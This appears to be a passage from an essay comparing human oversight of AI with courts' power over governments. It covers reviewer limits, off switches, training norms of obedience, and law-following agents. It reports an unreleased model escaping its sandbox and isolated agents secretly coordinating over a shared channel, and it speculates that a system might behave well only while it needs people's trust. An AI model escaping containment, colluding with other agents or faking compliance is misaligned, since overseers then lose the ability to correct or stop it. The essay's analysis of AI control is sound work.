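Overseers of AI may also get fewer second chances than courts do. The Pakistani judges whom Musharraf dismissed in November 2007 were back in office by March 2009. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which one failure means losing control for good. If each round of oversight had a 10 percent chance of such a failure, people would more likely than not have lost control by the seventh round.

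### Limiting the overseer to what it can prove

A weak overseer can also do harm by overruling decisions that were right. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested whether a narrower power of review would prevent this. One AI agent chose among seven options. It had to satisfy a fixed requirement first, such as staying within a budget, and then do the most good overall. A second agent reviewed the choice under one of two rules. Under the broad rule, its recommendation always replaced the original choice. Under the narrow rule, it could replace the choice only by proving that the choice broke the requirement and that its own recommendation did not. A program checked the proof against the facts of the task.

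Ali ran the test with two small models, Qwen and Mistral, on two sets of 96 tasks, one about policies that affect several groups and the other about public projects. The table shows by how many percentage points the narrow rule changed the share of tasks that ended with the best option.

| Tasks and model | First choice was already best | First choice broke the requirement | First choice was allowed but not best |
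|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen | +88.5 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Policies, Mistral | +88.5 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Projects, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Projects, Mistral | +40.6 | 0 | −87.5 |

With broad powers, both models replaced 85 of the 96 best policy choices with worse ones. The narrow rule prevented all of these replacements and almost never interfered when the first choice had broken the requirement. But it also stopped reviewers from improving choices that were allowed but mediocre, which they had often done well in the project tasks.

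Telling reviewers they could leave a choice alone was not a reliable substitute for the narrow rule. In a further test, Qwen kept all 48 of the best choices but also let 19 of 48 violations stand. Mistral replaced all 48 of the best choices. Both models could have escalated cases they were unsure about, but neither did.

The narrow rule resembles the ordinary limit on judicial review, under which a court may strike down an unlawful decision but may not replace it with one it prefers. Ali's results are a good argument for limiting AI reviewers in the same way wherever a breach is easy to define. They are not evidence that a weak reviewer can restrain a stronger agent, because the agent and the reviewer were always the same model. The program that checked the proof also had the true facts. In real disputes the stronger side often supplies the facts, and they may be false, as the US Army's were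 in *Korematsu*.

### A future to protect

A party that expects to lose power may obey courts now because it will need them later. An AI system might behave well for a similar reason if people give more freedom to systems that have followed the rules. Developers can strengthen this motive by starting a system on small tasks and extending its powers slowly.

But developers also replace their leading models within months. A system that expected to be replaced would have as little reason to protect its reputation as a dominant party has to protect the courts. Most governments that defy a court must deal with judges, voters and rival parties again the next year, but a system that escaped human control might never need its overseers' trust again. Its good record beforehand would therefore be poor evidence of what it would do if it had a chance to escape.

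Rivalry could also help. AI systems with different goals might each fear domination by the others and prefer a neutral referee. People might suit that role because they would be too weak to threaten any of the systems. Chile's military commanders accepted a constitution partly because each wanted limits on the others.

AI systems might be able to settle disputes among themselves, though, in which case they would have little need for a human referee. Ali cites an investigation of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a shared channel and developed their own conventions for assigning, vetoing and stopping work. Some risked their own tasks for group projects. Copies of one model also might not be rivals in the first place.

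### Training a norm of obedience

Lawyers and officials learn over many years that court orders bind them. A developer can try to train a similar norm into every copy of a model at once, and two recent documents differ on what that norm should be.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models puts human control above finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

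OpenAI leaves more to the model's judgement. Its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, is now based on five values, the most basic of which is faithfulness to what people intend. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The models must still stay within firm boundaries and accept human oversight. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter.

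Microsoft's rule is closer to the duty to obey a final judgment, which binds even a president who thinks the court was wrong. It is also easier to check, since a model either stops or carries on. OpenAI's approach should handle unforeseen situations better, but a model that weighs reasons may also find reasons for an exception. Fallon thinks presidents would make an exception if a ruling seemed badly wrong and the stakes were very high. It is probably safest to let a model use broad judgement about how to do a task, but not about whether to obey an order to stop.

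Writing down a norm does not ensure that a model has adopted it. Good behaviour under observation may make people's control look stronger than it is, much as a high compliance rate can make a timid court look more powerful than it is. People also hold each other to norms. American officials feared contempt findings largely because their colleagues would think less of them. An AI agent, however, may work mostly among copies of itself, which would share any failure in its training and so would not object.

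### The off switch

Developers today control the computers that run their models, and this advantage matters more than any of these conditions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Chief Justice Taney lacked this kind of control at Fort McHenry, where the soldiers guarding the gate did not work for him.

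The off switch still depends on people noticing a problem and being willing to act on it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company slowed training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds a second reason, which was early evidence that another model might be dangerously good at hacking. It is encouraging that the company could stop and did, at considerable cost. But the escape shows that containment can fail before anyone gives the order to stop.

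Human control could weaken even if no AI system escaped. If hospitals and banks came to depend on an AI system, turning it off might do more harm than leaving a fault in place. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies and governments towards such dependence, because those that insist on close human supervision will fall behind. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. A serious accident, a political reaction or an economic crisis could break that pattern.

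If developers lost the ability to stop a system, most of the other conditions would weaken too. People could still see breaches but could do little about them. The system would have a reason to keep their trust only while it needed something from them. The remaining restraint would be the norm it learned in training, which nobody could then correct. Courts are in a better position because even the strongest president needs other people to carry out a refusal to obey a ruling.

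OpenAI has proposed two ways to avoid relying on a norm alone. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to set out structured evidence of safety before they continue training their most advanced models. Courts usually review a government's act afterwards, which would be too late if the act could not be undone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, also calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. It warns that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

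The limits would apply to OpenAI's competitors too, so the proposal is partly self-interested. That may be a strength, since parties in the insurance account also accept limits on themselves to bind their rivals. The estimates by Engels and colleagues also support the proposal, because in most of their games the overseer's chances fall as the gap grows. The proposal would work only if every leading developer joined and each could check that the others complied.

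### When the officials are AI agents

AI could also weaken the courts themselves, which depend on officials being unwilling to defy them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that human soldiers and police can question or refuse orders. AI agents under a government's control would not be moved by personal conviction to challenge it. AI surveillance might also let a government break up protests before they grew, so a movement like the Pakistani lawyers' might never start.

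Suppose an unlawful order needs ten officials to carry it out, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one refuses. If ten copies of one AI model do the same jobs, they will probably all make the same decision, so the chance of any refusal falls to about 10 percent. Real officials influence one another, so the true difference would be smaller. But whether any AI agent refuses could depend almost entirely on how one company trained the model.

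The American government has begun using AI widely while cutting its expert staff. Federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, several hundred of them "high-impact", and the administration has made more career officials easy to fire, according to Caputo. Many of these uses probably don't replace anyone who could have refused an order. Caputo is hopeful that AI could strengthen courts by letting judges search huge records and test an agency's assumptions easily. He proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system's purpose, testing and changes, and that judges defer to agencies that have properly audited their systems. These measures would help a court find out what an agency had done, but the court would still need someone to carry out its order.

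In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for would benefit. They argue that the law has always assumed human agents must obey it whatever their employer wants, which stops employers from profiting by having someone else break the law for them. An AI agent without that duty would let employers do this. In government, a law-following agent could carry out a court's order against the wishes of the Attorney General, which judges have never been sure a marshal would do. It might also be more dependable than human staff, who can stall or lose paperwork.

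Existing law may be a poor guide for such agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when a person does them but damaging when AI systems do them faster or on a vast scale. Many legal rules also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. An agent that followed only the letter of the law might become very good at obeying a ruling while defeating its purpose, as the Social Security Administration did with its claimants.

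It is also unclear whose reading of the law the agent should follow. Trump's officials say they comply with "lawful" orders, and an agent that accepted their view of which orders were lawful would not restrain them. An agent that relied on its own reading could block policies that courts would have upheld. Agents should probably treat a court's order as binding until a higher court suspends it, as human officials are already required to do. But if a dictator controlled the courts, agents built this way would enforce his judges' rulings more reliably than people would.

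Governments may not want AI agents that can refuse orders. The Pentagon cut off Anthropic after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its model. A company refusing a contract term is different from an agent refusing an illegal order, but a government that objects to the company's refusal is unlikely to buy agents that could refuse its orders. Legislators could require agencies to use law-following agents, but if an administration ignored the requirement, judges would have to enforce it, probably with help from officials the agents had not yet replaced.
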